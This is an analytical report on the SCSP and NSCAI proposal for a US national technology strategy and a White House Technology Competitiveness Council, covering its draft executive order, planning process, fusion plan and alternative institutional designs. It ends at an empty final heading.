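# The SCSP proposal for a US national technology strategy and a White House Technology Competitiveness Council

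## Where did the idea of a White House technology council come from?

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a privately funded American policy group led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It wants the White House to write a national technology strategy, a regularly renewed document that sets priorities across critical technologies and aligns policy and budgets with them. It also wants a new White House body, the Technology Competitiveness Council, to write the strategy and oversee its execution. SCSP's *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (2023) sets out a process for making the strategy and an organizational home for it. The idea for the council predates SCSP. A federal commission, also led by Schmidt, proposed the council in October 2020 and published a draft executive order for it five months later.

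### The offices already in place

Several bodies close to the president already handle parts of technology policy. The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates security policy, including defense, intelligence and foreign affairs, and the National Economic Council (NEC) coordinates economic policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates research policy. Its director supervises the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), where federal agencies coordinate their science policies. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of outside advisers without executive power. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agencies' budgets and assembles the president's yearly budget request to Congress.

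Congress gave the NSC its mandate by statute and created OSTP by another statute in 1976. President Bill Clinton created the NSTC and the NEC by executive order in 1993. A president can create a body by executive order without a vote in Congress and staff it with existing executive branch employees, but the next president can revoke the order just as easily. An order also cannot appropriate money or take away powers that Congress has given to a department. A statute is slower because it has to pass both chambers, but it can authorize money and stays in force when the administration changes.

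The commission that proposed the technology council compared the NSC, OSTP and the NEC, and judged that only the NSC worked in practice as its mandate described. OSTP is also established by statute, so a statute does not guarantee that a body will work as intended.

### A commission on AI proposes a council for all technology

That commission was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created through the defense authorization act for 2019. Its 15 members came from technology companies, research, universities and national security, and senior members of Congress nominated many of them. According to the commission's list of commissioners, Mac Thornberry, a Republican former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt, who became chair. Jack Reed, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, nominated Robert Work, a former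 deputy secretary of defense, who became vice chair. The commission could advise Congress and the White House but had no power to implement anything, as MeriTalk reported in *NSCAI Approves 71 Recommendations to Boost U.S. AI Strategy*.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had a mandate to cover AI and "associated technologies", which the commissioners read broadly. By 2020, in the *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, they were making proposals on biotechnology, quantum computing and microelectronics. They argued that these fields were too interconnected for separate plans, and that someone in the White House had to be responsible for all of them. Recommendation 4.1 of the report already used the council's name, and proposed that the vice president chair it and an assistant to the president run it day to day.

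The commissioners based their case more on how power works in the White House than on technology. Departments such as Treasury and Commerce can act both at home and abroad, but only in narrow sectors, so disputes that span economics, security and technology go to the president, or to the vice president acting for the president. The commissioners thought an assistant to the president could settle these disputes in theory, but few cabinet secretaries would accept the outcome. Below the president, power belongs to whoever sets the agenda and drafts the options, and each existing staff drafts options that favor the concerns of its own office and the groups it deals with.

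Before settling on a new council, NSCAI considered enlarging each of the existing offices:

- The NSC had the largest staff and seventy years of practice. It lacked the expertise to weigh domestic economic choices, and the commissioners expected it to lean too far toward protecting technology at the expense of open research and trade.
- OSTP knew the research system and the universities. Its strength was in basic research, though, and on most economic and security questions it had only ever advised.
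- The NEC had close ties to industry and could check the influence of the security agencies. But it had historically spoken for free trade and light regulation, and it had no working process for bringing cabinet secretaries together.

Promoting any of these, the commissioners argued, would weaken the other two and preserve the flaws of the present structure. A new council might not avoid the problem, since by their own account it would seat much the same people as the existing ones. They argued that a vice president's rank would help, because a vice president could speak for the president, while an official below the level of assistant to the president would "be trampled" by those who held that title. They acknowledged that the job would require a vice president who wanted to be an administrator, and that many have preferred to be counselors.

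Schmidt's example was the National Space Council, which Vice President Mike Pence then chaired. "It really matters how high you are in the organization," he told reporters, as quoted in Defense One's *66 Ways to Beat China in AI* (2020). The commission also chose its timing deliberately. The presidential election was weeks away, and the commission wanted whoever won to have the ideas ready for use, Breaking Defense (2020) reported.

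The final report followed in March 2021. Its opening letter, Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, compared the proposal to the creation of the NSC. They wrote that the country had built that council for the world after the Second World War and now needed one for AI and related technologies. The comparison makes the proposal's ambition clear, but it is legally loose because the NSC has a statute, while the commission attached an executive order, which any later president could cancel.

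The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2021 chapter on the council, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, said that the new body would fill the gaps between the existing councils and replace none of them. The commission's report from autumn 2020 had given the same assurance, but had also said more bluntly that the NEC, the NSC and OSTP "must cede elements of their portfolios" to the new body. The 2021 chapter also denied that the commission was asking for a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

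### The draft executive order

The full text of the order is in an annex to the commission's blueprint for the same chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*. The vice president would chair the council. The other named members would be the heads of seven departments (State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security), the director of OMB, the US trade representative, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and five assistants to the president. Four of the assistant posts already existed, for national security, science and technology, economic policy and domestic policy. The order would create the fifth, an Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness, who would head the council's staff.

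The chair was free to add other agency heads and would probably have needed to. The strategy had to cover talent and counterintelligence, but the secretaries of education and labor and the director of national intelligence were not automatic members. Any member could send a senior official in their place.

Section 3 of the draft gave the council five functions. It would advise the president on technology competitiveness, write the National Technology Strategy and oversee its implementation, and serve as a forum for balancing security, economic and technological interests. It would also coordinate policies across departments, so that measures to promote and to protect American technology reinforced each other, and "synchronize budgets and strategies" with the National Technology Strategy, in consultation with the director of OMB.

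The first strategy was due within a year of the order and a new one every year after that. Each had to contain nine elements:

1. an assessment of how well the government was preserving the US lead in key technologies and keeping rivals from gaining by them;
2. a review of existing technology policy, including long-range goals;
3. an analysis of technology trends and of US sectors' standing against strategic competitors;
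4. the sectors critical to long-term resilience, from design and manufacturing to supply chains and markets;
5. domestic incentives, including for costly sectors that national security depends on;
6. protective measures such as targeted export controls, investment screening and counterintelligence;
7. priority areas for research and development, with funding for gaps that private companies leave;
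8. programs to develop talent and to bring skilled people into federal service;
9. ways to build international partnerships.

A year is a short cycle for a document this broad. Several of the elements, especially the third, require detailed comparisons of American and foreign industries, but the draft created no analytic office to make them and set no staff size or budget. The Office of Administration, which provides services to the White House, would supply people and money as far as appropriations allowed, and member agencies would lend more. The council would submit the strategy to the president, but the order did not require anyone to publish it or send it to Congress.

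The draft order would create an Advisory Committee on Technology Competitiveness. The president could appoint up to 16 unpaid members from outside the federal government, one of whom would co-chair the committee with the new assistant to the president. Its advice would be for the council's use only, and the committee would lapse after two years unless the president extended it. The order does not include a more ambitious idea that NSCAI had listed in 2020, a high-level forum where companies could share information about threats, raise objections to policy and form partnerships with the government.

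### What the council could compel

On paper, the council's firmest powers were over information and procedure. Agency heads had to provide the assistance and information the chair asked for, within the law and "as appropriate". Council members had to make sure their departments cooperated. Agencies on the council had to lend staff and office support on reasonable request, where practicable and within their existing appropriations. The chair, or the new assistant on the chair's instruction, decided what the council discussed, which mattered if the commissioners were right that power below the president lies in setting the agenda.

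They fall well short of authority to command, though. Under section 2, the council's work "shall not interfere with existing lines of authority" in the departments. Section 6 protected any authority that a department held by law, as well as OMB's functions in preparing budget proposals. Clauses like those in section 6 are routine in executive orders and don't show that the commission was especially timid, but they considerably limit the council's budget function. The council was to synchronize budgets, but only by consulting OMB, whose budget role the order left unchanged. The seventh element of the strategy includes "directing funding" to research gaps, but no clause in the order gave the council the means to do so.

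Suppose the strategy had called for a new quantum research program and the Department of Energy had left it out of its budget request. The council could have obtained the department's figures, raised the matter with its other members and asked OMB to change the request. If the department and OMB had both refused, the only remaining step in the text was for the vice president to take the matter to the president. Even if the president had sided with the council, Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

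The draft order also required the council to coordinate with the NSC on matters that were mainly about national security. It had to do so through the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, under procedures that respected the NSC's legal authority. An executive order could hardly have overridden that authority, which comes from Congress. But the draft had no rule for deciding which matters were mainly about security, and the NSC could plausibly have claimed export controls, investment screening and counterintelligence, all of which belonged in the strategy.

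In 2020, NSCAI said the vice president could direct cabinet secretaries to act. Neither the draft order nor the Constitution gave the vice president that authority, so it would have had to come from the president case by case. The commissioners seem to have understood this, because they called the president's determination to use the council the prerequisite for its success.

### From the commission to SCSP

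NSCAI finished its work in 2021, and most of its leadership carried on outside government. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2021), led by Schmidt, announced its launch on October 5 of that year. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges to Continue Its Work* that Schmidt was putting his own money into the effort. SCSP was a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Schmidt Innovation Fund.

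The new group's board included Work; Thornberry, who had nominated Schmidt to the commission; Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense for policy; and Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Staff List* has Bajraktari at the top, followed by the chief of staff, the director of operations, the general counsel and the head of communications. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Meet the SCSP team* lists all five in senior posts. When SCSP later backed the council, largely the same people were backing their own earlier idea, so their support should not count as a second, independent opinion. Their standing had also changed, since the law had required the commission to report to Congress and the president, whereas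 SCSP had to find its own audience.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) was modeled on a Cold War effort, the Special Studies Project. Nelson Rockefeller launched that project in 1956, with Henry Kissinger as its director, to work out what the country should do about the Soviet Union, an ideological rival that was catching up in nuclear weapons. Its papers became a book, *Prospect for America*. Bajraktari told senators that Kissinger had urged the founding of SCSP, and Kissinger wrote the opening letter for its first large report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022). Like Rockefeller's project, SCSP divided its work among panels. It had six, covering technology platforms, the economy, society, foreign policy, defense and intelligence.

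SCSP held 4 board meetings and 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts for that report between October 2021 and August 2022. Its staff also had over 400 further exchanges with people in government, business, universities and civil society. The staff wrote the report and acknowledged that some of the people they consulted might not endorse it. They described it as only the "why and what" of a competitiveness agenda, and promised detailed action plans and organizational requirements over the following year.

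## How would a national technology strategy be made?

In its September 2022 report, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) bases its argument for a strategy on three technologies in which the United States noticed its weakness late: microchips, fifth-generation wireless networks (5G) and AI. The American share of world chip manufacturing had fallen to a historic low, and a few companies in East Asia made all the most advanced chips. Chinese companies were on their way to supplying 5G hardware to much of the world before the United States had its own product to offer. China began investing in a national AI plan in 2017, and the American counterpart came four years later from NSCAI, a temporary commission.

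Washington acted in all three cases. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with billions of dollars for chip factories and research, and the government used diplomacy and export controls to slow the spread of Chinese 5G equipment. SCSP's staff credited these efforts with averting crises, but complained that each response came after the weakness was plain and that the government was no better able to spot the next one. *A Competitiveness Agenda*, the summary chapter of the same report, predicted that the country would go on playing "strategic tech whack-a-mole" unless something changed.

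The reactions were late, but SCSP picked these cases because they went badly. Its own assessments put the United States ahead in cloud computing and internet platforms, which private companies built without a national strategy. It is also unclear whether an earlier warning would have saved the chip factories. Companies moved production to Asia because it made business sense, as SCSP's staff acknowledged, so the government would still have had to pay to keep the factories at home.

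For 2025 to 2030, SCSP prioritized six areas: AI, computing, networks, biotechnology, energy generation and storage, and smart manufacturing. The first five are "general purpose technologies", which, like electricity, change many industries. SCSP included manufacturing because it combines the other five. SCSP's staff chose the period partly because they expected China to push hardest before its aging population and slowing economy ended its opportunity. They also wanted proposals ready for the administration that would take office in 2025.

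### Six functions

NSCAI's draft order listed nine things the strategy had to contain but did not specify how the council would work them out. *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, the report of the Special Competitive Studies Project's platforms panel, proposed a process with six functions: strategy, study, curate, resource, implement and organize. People and companies outside government could choose whether to take part.

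The council, or whatever body the government set up instead, would make the strategy. It would use a set of questions about each technology to help decide which ones need a national effort.

The study function would supply much of the information. Venture capital firms, universities, federally funded research centers, consultants, banks and think tanks already do horizon scanning, the systematic tracking of emerging technologies, for their own purposes. SCSP wanted them to share their findings with the government. A central office could collect these and send back an anonymized summary, or the participants could exchange them directly. SCSP tried an informal network of this kind in its first year. It expected most organizations to share their conclusions more readily than their methods. In return for sharing, participants could check for their own blind spots, get help protecting their technology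 from theft, or press for changes in regulation.

In the curate function, technologists from the United States and abroad would help turn a priority into a Technology Action Plan, which joins one concrete technology goal to the policy, money, infrastructure and talent it needs. How much the government has to do depends on the market:

- Internet platforms grew up commercially, so the government's task is to help keep the lead.
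- Self-driving cars needed a push, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA gave with a prize competition in 2004.
- Integrated circuits had no commercial buyers at first. The government accounted for all demand until 1964.
- In Ukraine, companies offered satellite internet and other services, and so showed governments uses for technology that they might have missed.

The resource function would bring in investors, including venture capital and private equity firms, foundations and wealthy individuals. Venture funds usually run for about ten years, and a new reactor or material can take longer than that to reach the market. In 2019 about three quarters of venture investment in American startups went to software and to consumer and business products, according to figures from Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda that SCSP cited. SCSP recommended separate investor meetings for each sector because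 the obstacles differ. Flying taxis face uncertain regulation, for example, while other technologies mainly need a lot of money up front. Such meetings could help investors find projects, but the government would need subsidies, prizes or guaranteed purchases to make a bad investment attractive.

The council would take over again for implementation and follow each plan across administrations. SCSP argues fairly persuasively that NASA could complete the Apollo program because the moon landing was its job, but that no single agency is responsible for AI or for American strength in biotechnology.

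Everyone involved would share the last function, "organize", which means learning from the work how to restructure American research and industry. The result would be a charter called "Endless Frontier 2.0", after *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report by the engineer Vannevar Bush that shaped postwar science funding. This is the vaguest part of the process because it has no deadline and no one is assigned to write the charter.

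### How the council would choose

In 2022, the Special Competitive Studies Project published three groups of seven questions for choosing technologies. The first group is about the technology itself, such as whether it could change the military balance, transform the economy or speed up many other fields, and whether whoever develops it first keeps the advantage. The second group covers whether rivals are ahead or trying to get ahead, and how they would react to an American effort. The third covers the domestic ecosystem, meaning the companies, researchers, investors and rules that a technology depends on at home. It includes whether the market is already producing enough of an advantage, what is holding progress back, and whether allies have skills or materials to contribute.

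SCSP told policymakers not to expect a score or threshold that decides which technologies qualify, and left the judgment to them. This is sensible because a points system would give false precision to guesses about the future, but it means two councils could give the same answers to all 21 questions and still choose different technologies. It would also be hard to show afterwards that a choice had broken the rules. None of the questions covers what a national effort would cost or what else the country could do with the money.

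### What goes into a Technology Action Plan

A plan has a technical part and a policy part. The technical part sets a bold goal and a realistic timeline, and explains how to reach the goal in enough detail for investors to judge the approach. It also estimates the project's funding needs, identifies possible sources, and specifies the team or teams that will do the work. SCSP called this part a "minimum viable solution", adapting a term that startups use for the simplest product worth releasing. The policy part covers infrastructure, supply chains, laws and regulations, incentives for industry, and talent.

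Each plan also names a "national mission manager", one person who is responsible for the result. The manager must have the authority to make the participating agencies act and must report regularly to elected leaders. NSCAI's draft order gave the council no such authority to delegate, so the president or Congress would have to grant it.

SCSP kept these plans separate from what it called a techno-industrial strategy, which covers the economic inputs that many technologies share. In its economy panel's report, SCSP gave that strategy five pillars: production of critical inputs, digital infrastructure ("pipes"), a skilled workforce, American financial leadership, and measures against unfair Chinese practices. An action plan for a new battery would set a goal for the battery, while the techno-industrial strategy would secure the minerals and train the workers. The two overlap in practice, as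 in SCSP's own example of a 5G plan, which would mostly be about infrastructure.

### The fusion plan

In 2022, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) wrote an example plan for fusion energy, which is released when light atomic nuclei join. At the time, private investors had put about $5 billion into fusion, and 21 of the world's 35 known fusion companies were in the United States. Companies expected that by 2024 or 2025 they would get more energy out of a fusion reaction than they put in. The plan aimed to have at least three pilot plants in the United States delivering power to the grid by 2030.

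The Department of Energy treated fusion as basic science. SCSP wanted Congress to create an Office of Fusion Energy in the department, with a commercial mission and its own budget authority. The department's lead fusion coordinator could serve as the national mission manager, who would keep several technical approaches in competition and lead a study of weak points in the supply chain.

SCSP asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to settle the basic framework for regulating fusion within a year. It wanted the commission to treat fusion plants more like particle accelerators than like fission reactors, and warned that fission rules would probably drive companies abroad. The commission voted for the lighter approach in April 2023.

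The plan was less definite about money. SCSP gave no total cost for reaching the 2030 goal, although it says an action plan should include one. Congress had authorized $325 million for a program that pays companies as they reach agreed milestones but had appropriated only $50 million, and SCSP asked for the full amount. It also asked for access to clean energy tax credits and regular funding for two smaller programs. One of these, run by the energy research agency ARPA-E, had put $30 million into one set of fusion projects that attracted $570 million in private money, and $40 million into another that attracted $200 million. These figures don't show how much investors would have spent without the grants.

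SCSP has since returned to fusion on a larger scale. It set up a 13-member commission under Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Jim Risch, a Republican. In October 2025 the commission asked for $10 billion and several demonstration plants, as Camacho, Marshall and Portuondo (2025) reported in *Bipartisan panel calls on US to inject $10B into fusion power*. That is about thirty times the $325 million in the first plan, though the request covers more. The commissioners estimated that China had invested at least $6.5 billion in fusion since 2023, almost three times what the Energy Department's fusion program had received, according to Nuclear News' *Bipartisan commission report urges national fusion strategy* (2025).

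In late 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a federal laser laboratory, achieved fusion ignition. SCSP's *Bipartisan Commission Releases Final Report, Urges Bold National Strategy* (2025) describes this as proof of the science. Building fusion plants is a different problem, and with about four years left, the 2030 goal looks very ambitious.

### Would the government choose well?

Governments have a mixed record with industrial policy, and officials who pick technologies may pick the wrong ones or keep funding them too long. SCSP conceded that "industrial policy" is a fraught label but argued that targeted intervention can fill gaps and provide public goods where the market falls short. Outside experts would inform the choices, and the government would leave working markets mostly alone, which offers some protection against these mistakes. The fusion plan backs several technical approaches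 and pays for milestones, so it doesn't depend on one company.

These safeguards help more with choosing among companies than with choosing the technology. If every form of fusion turns out to be too expensive, the investment will fail despite competition between designs. Under SCSP's checklist, a plan under way should have a capable leader, the right participants, enough resources, an ambitious timeline and a reporting process. A plan could meet all five criteria and still be a mistake, and the checklist has no test for when to stop. SCSP's models, which include the Apollo program, the early internet and the Covid vaccine program Operation Warp Speed, all succeeded, so they show that the government can carry out such projects but not how often it fails.

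The strategy could also end up following fashion. SCSP's *Welcome to the Arena* (2025) draws on 112 lists of priority technologies that governments, companies and other organizations had published or updated since 2022. On American industry lists, explicit mentions of AI rose from 11 to 29 percent of entries, which SCSP linked to the release of ChatGPT. A council that mainly gathered opinions like these each year would probably have noticed AI's importance at about the same time as everyone else.

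### Who would benefit from the priorities?

The investors and companies that advise on priorities could also profit from them. In the same survey, biotechnology and health, financial technology and AI came top in 15 lists from American investors and startup accelerators, while none of the 14 lists from government bodies mentioned financial technology. Investors may see things that officials miss, but they look for good returns, and a technology can offer those without mattering much to the country.

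SCSP is close to the people its proposed process would consult. The advisers to its platforms panel included Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and investor. The fusion plan draws on private conversations with fusion companies, and its figures for the private money that ARPA-E grants attracted come from Senate testimony by Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems. These ties don't make the advice wrong, and anyone writing a fusion plan would be expected to talk to the people who build the machines. But the plan recommends more public money and lighter regulation for their industry.

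The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) argued, in effect, that the government needs companies' help because much of the knowledge is in private hands. Its staff found many companies "willing and even eager to think for the nation". SCSP also wanted the body in charge to do its own independent analysis, so that officials could check the companies' advice against it. Still, it listed the chance to lobby for regulatory changes among the reasons for companies to join, and its account of the six functions has no rules on disclosing investments or stepping aside from a decision. Such rules would be an obvious addition, and the government already applies them to many outside advisers. SCSP noted that the National Security Council avoids routine contact with companies partly so as not to seem to play favorites. It treated this practice mainly as an obstacle, though it is also a safeguard.

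### Was the United States really too late?

*Welcome to the Arena* updated SCSP's 2022 comparison of the United States and China in twelve technologies in January 2025. One of its stated purposes was to simulate the work of a technology council. For each technology, it gives the current leader, the likely direction of the competition, and SCSP's confidence in its judgment.

SCSP had high confidence that China led in advanced batteries. In 2023 China could make 1,705 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year and the United States 93. American policy had begun to respond, and the number of battery facilities had grown from two in 2019 to more than 34 in 2024. SCSP called the trend contested, with low confidence. In *Semiconductors* (2025), SCSP had high confidence that the United States led. In 2022 it had listed both semiconductors and AI as contested. By 2025 it had the United States ahead in both,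 as well as in quantum computing and synthetic biology, though it thought China was narrowing the gap in all of these except semiconductors.

American AI companies are still ahead in late 2026, even though the United States has no Technology Competitiveness Council. This is consistent with SCSP's argument, which allowed that markets sometimes produce a national advantage by themselves. AI may be such a case, with enormous private investment and customers ready to pay. The government also played a part by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, although SCSP found that weak enforcement had limited the effect. Nobody knows whether a council would have increased the lead or slowed the companies down.

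Batteries fit SCSP's argument better, but they don't confirm it. The United States reacted late and China is far ahead, but China also refines most battery minerals and has a huge manufacturing base, so an earlier American plan might have changed little, or cost more than it was worth. *Tech Edge* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes similarly mixed results. China made breakthroughs in robotics and used its control of rare earth processing as a weapon in 2025, but still could not produce a certified jet engine.

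A better test would be to name technologies early, record what the government should do about them, and check the results years later. SCSP's Tech Scorecard, which it describes as a standardized and repeatable successor to its earlier comparisons, could help with part of this. According to SCSP's *Project Overview*, the scorecard fills a gap because US intelligence agencies analyze China's capabilities but have no mandate to compare them with America's. Repeated scores could show whether SCSP spots a weakness before it becomes obvious, but not whether a council would have fixed it.

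## Why does SCSP want a new council rather than the existing White House offices?

SCSP did not endorse the council at first. In *A Competitiveness Agenda* (September 2022), it complained that the United States had no hub to run a technology strategy, but said only that "several viable options exist" for building one. The hub would coordinate agencies and companies, produce original analysis and carry out action plans, though SCSP saw no need for one body to do all three.

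In the first chapter of the same report, the Special Competitive Studies Project described three ways to create a hub. The president could issue an executive order, or Congress could pass a law. If the government did nothing, a public-private partnership could do the analysis and bring people together, but it would have little ability to carry out policy. Bills for a Technology Competitiveness Council and an Office of Global Competition Analysis (OCA) were already before Congress, and SCSP called them "worthy of study". It did not choose among the three routes and suggested that they could be combined.

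In *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, SCSP compared four models and ranked the council, paired with the OCA, first. SCSP's *From the Lab to the Grid* (2023), a separate edition of the fusion plan, dates that publication to November 2022.

### Eight criteria

The Special Competitive Studies Project reasoned that if it knew why existing institutions had fallen behind, it could work out what a better one would need. It listed eight things:

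1. access to senior government leaders;
2. the capacity to deal regularly with private-sector leaders;
3. a "competitive lens", which means judging technology by its part in the contest with rivals, including its effects on the economy and society as well as on defense;
4. a broad range of technologies;
5. independent analysis, mostly on subjects the body picks for itself;
6. an "accountable action arm" that can make agencies act and that answers for the results;
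7. longevity, with some continuity of staff as well as of the institution;
8. a signal to the government, companies and the public that the country's leaders take the competition seriously.

SCSP didn't expect any organization to excel at all eight criteria, because some of them conflict. For example, officials who work close to the president have less time for long-range analysis. SCSP gave each model an overall verdict in words but did not say how much each criterion counted towards it.

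### What was wrong with the existing offices

SCSP judged three existing bodies against this list. The NSC had influence with the president and a strong record of getting agencies to carry out the president's wishes. But SCSP expected urgent business to crowd out long-range planning, and doubted that the NSC would ever set up a horizon-scanning office that looked far beyond security. NSC staff also turn over quickly, and a president can reorganize the NSC at any time.

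OSTP had the scientific breadth that the NSC lacked, but its access to the president was intermittent and it had too little authority over other agencies to make them follow a plan. It could have passed the horizon scanning to the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center that supports it, but in 2020 the institute had only 40 full-time staff and a budget of $4.74 million. SCSP also worried that the president would lose a source of advice on the rest of science if OSTP became a competition office.

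SCSP considered the NSTC even weaker, because it was little known and agencies could go around the president's science adviser. SCSP also pointed out that the NSTC had been legally required to consider national competitiveness since 2007, yet the government had still not mobilized. This criticism is fair, but the new council could run into the same problem, since it would begin with little more than a mandate.

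SCSP left out the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology because it only gives advice. SCSP did not review the National Economic Council, although the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had considered enlarging that council two years earlier. This omission weakens the claim that no existing office could do the job.

### The four models

| Model | What it would involve | SCSP's verdict |
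|---|---|---|
| Reform of existing offices | A stronger technology role for the NSC, with staff from OSTP and the NEC | Moderately effective |
| Technology Competitiveness Council with the OCA | A new White House council and a separate analytic office | Highly effective |
| US Advanced Technology Forum (USATF) | A nonprofit chartered by Congress | Moderately effective |
| Private organization | A similar nonprofit paid for by philanthropy | Less effective |

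SCSP considered a model that would reform the existing White House offices. A deputy national security adviser would work mainly on emerging technology, supported by a small secretariat with rotating staff from the NSC, OSTP and the NEC. President Biden had created a similar post in 2021, but its holder also had to handle cybersecurity. The director of OSTP would become a permanent full member of the NSC, more people would hold jobs in both OSTP and the NSC, and the NSC's planning staff would gain one or two technology directors. SCSP liked this model's access to power and clear line of command, but rated it lower because the White House had no capacity for long-term independent analysis, staff would get pulled into crises, and the next president could undo the changes.

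The council and the OCA did well on almost everything, but SCSP thought neither would be enough alone. The council would bring access and authority, and the OCA would bring analysis and a stable staff. SCSP also thought that closeness to the president could pull the strategy towards short-term political goals, and that companies might not share data with a government office for fear that regulators would use it against them.

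USATF would avoid some of that fear because it would be outside the government. Congress would define its mission, and its board would include cabinet-level officials and outside experts. It could write action plans and look for investors, but it could not change regulations or direct federal money, and presidents could ignore it.

A private organization would have the same limits but no charter and no officials on its board. SCSP noted that people constantly question the independence of think tanks because of who funds them. SCSP is such an organization, so it rated its own kind of institution lowest. This is slight evidence of its honesty, though the option it chose was its leaders' own earlier idea.

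### How the three bodies would divide the work

SCSP's final recommendation had the council and the OCA at its core. It also included USATF, but this forum was closer to an optional extra, since SCSP's announcement of the report said that the council and the OCA "could be further supported" by it.

The OCA would sit outside the White House, perhaps as a new federally funded research center. Its permanent staff, people on loan from agencies, and fellows from outside the government would watch for emerging developments, using government data and any data companies chose to share. The council's staff would write Technology Action Plans for the technologies the OCA identified as strategic, oversee the appointment of the national mission managers, and bring public and private investors together. The vice president or a new assistant to the president would lead the council so that other White House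 offices could not easily sideline it.

USATF was supposed to help because a small White House staff could deal with only so many investors, and some companies would talk more freely to a nonprofit. The forum would do its own horizon scanning with industry and universities, and give investors a place to learn about projects and tell officials what they needed.

Suppose the OCA noticed that Chinese companies were pulling ahead in a new type of battery. The council would draft a plan, find a mission manager and get the departments of Energy and Commerce to take part. USATF might learn from manufacturers that the main obstacle was a component shortage, and could look for investors to fund a supplier. This division of labor is sensible on paper, but the OCA and USATF would both assess the same technologies, and the council and USATF would both approach the same investors. SCSP did not explain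 whose assessment would prevail if the OCA thought the battery was vital and USATF didn't.

### Is the comparison fair?

The biggest problem with SCSP's comparison is that it marked down the reform model for lacking an independent analytic office, then gave the council one. Congress could create the OCA and have it work for a reformed NSC and OSTP. That combination would have the same analysts and long-serving staff, and companies would have the same place to talk to the government away from politics. SCSP combined models when it added USATF to the winning model, but it never tested reform with the OCA, so the comparison doesn't show what the council would add once the OCA exists.

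SCSP was also inconsistent about the White House. It said of the reform model that White House restrictions hinder regular contact with companies and that political closeness might put some of them off, but it said of the council model that being in the White House would make companies take the council more seriously. Both effects are plausible, but both would apply to either model.

SCSP also argued that staff turnover at the NSC would make it hard for a mission manager to see a long project through. But its own plan would place the mission manager at the council or alongside it, and SCSP accepted that the council alone would lack continuity of staff. The OCA's analysts might stay for many years, but they would not run the projects.

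"Signal priority" favors a new body almost by definition, since founding an institution attracts more attention than reorganizing one. But the signal is likely to fade. If the council announced a strategy and then lost its first budget fight, companies and agencies would conclude that they could safely ignore it.

None of the eight criteria covers how long a model would take to set up, how much it would cost or how much friction it would cause with existing offices. SCSP admitted that reform would provoke less resistance and that the council would have to assert itself in a crowded field, but it put both remarks under "signal priority". Removing "signal priority" would probably not change the ranking, because the OCA gives the council model such an advantage on analysis and continuity, but adding the OCA to the reform model might change it.

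### Can a law keep a council alive?

SCSP thought a statute would give the new council the best chance of lasting, but conceded that presidents have wide discretion over White House offices. It cited the National Space Council, which Congress established in 1989 but was dormant from 1993 to 2017. Schmidt had used the same example in 2020 to show how much a vice president's rank could achieve. Both uses are reasonable, because the Space Council's influence depended on whether the president wanted to use it.

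The Space Council became inactive in 1993, but the NEC and the NSTC, both created by executive order that year, have survived every change of president since. SCSP nevertheless faulted the NSTC for lacking longevity because an executive order created it. These few cases aren't conclusive, but they suggest that a White House office lasts when presidents find it useful, and that its legal basis matters less than SCSP assumed.

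A legal charter may better protect bodies outside the White House, such as the OCA and USATF. SCSP's precedents for USATF were the US Institute of Peace and the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress had backed since the 1980s. That argument looks weaker now than it did in 2022, because the Trump administration took control of the Institute of Peace in March 2025 and fired most of its staff.

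### Other designs

SCSP took much of its reform model from other people's proposals. For both the deputy national security adviser and the shared secretariat, it cited *Trust the Process* (2021), which Loren DeJonge Schulman and Ainikki Riikonen wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It also cited a 2020 paper on the NSC by Brendan McCord and Zoe Weinberg for the deputy's post. Schulman and Riikonen described OSTP as "more as a technical advisor than [a] strategic lead", which helps explain why a reformer would start from the NSC.

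This design would be faster. A president could appoint the deputy without waiting for Congress, and the deputy could use the NSC's existing procedures for getting departments to agree, while a new council would have to build that authority from nothing. SCSP's best reply is that foreign crises would keep distracting an NSC deputy from long-term work, such as a ten-year plan for fusion. This is convincing up to a point, but a vice president who chairs a technology council would also have many distractions.

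SCSP based its argument that analysts need independence on *Building the Analytical Capacity to Support Critical Technology Strategy*, a 2022 paper by Erica Fuchs, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It also cited her for the worry that companies would hesitate to share data with the government, and for doubts that a private organization could attract the best people from industry and universities. Because Fuchs concentrated on analysis, her work supports the OCA much more directly than the council. A government could follow her advice without changing the White House offices.

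In 2021, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation published two proposals, one for a National Competitiveness Council and one for a National Advanced Industry and Technology Agency. The agency is the more interesting alternative to SCSP's council because an agency can have its own programs and money, whereas a White House council mostly has to persuade others to spend theirs. SCSP cited both proposals but did not include an agency among its four models, which is odd because its own fusion plan relies on a new office with its own budget. An agency would need a law and regular appropriations, and it would have less standing than the White House in a dispute between cabinet departments, but it deserved a place in the comparison.

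### What SCSP asked for later

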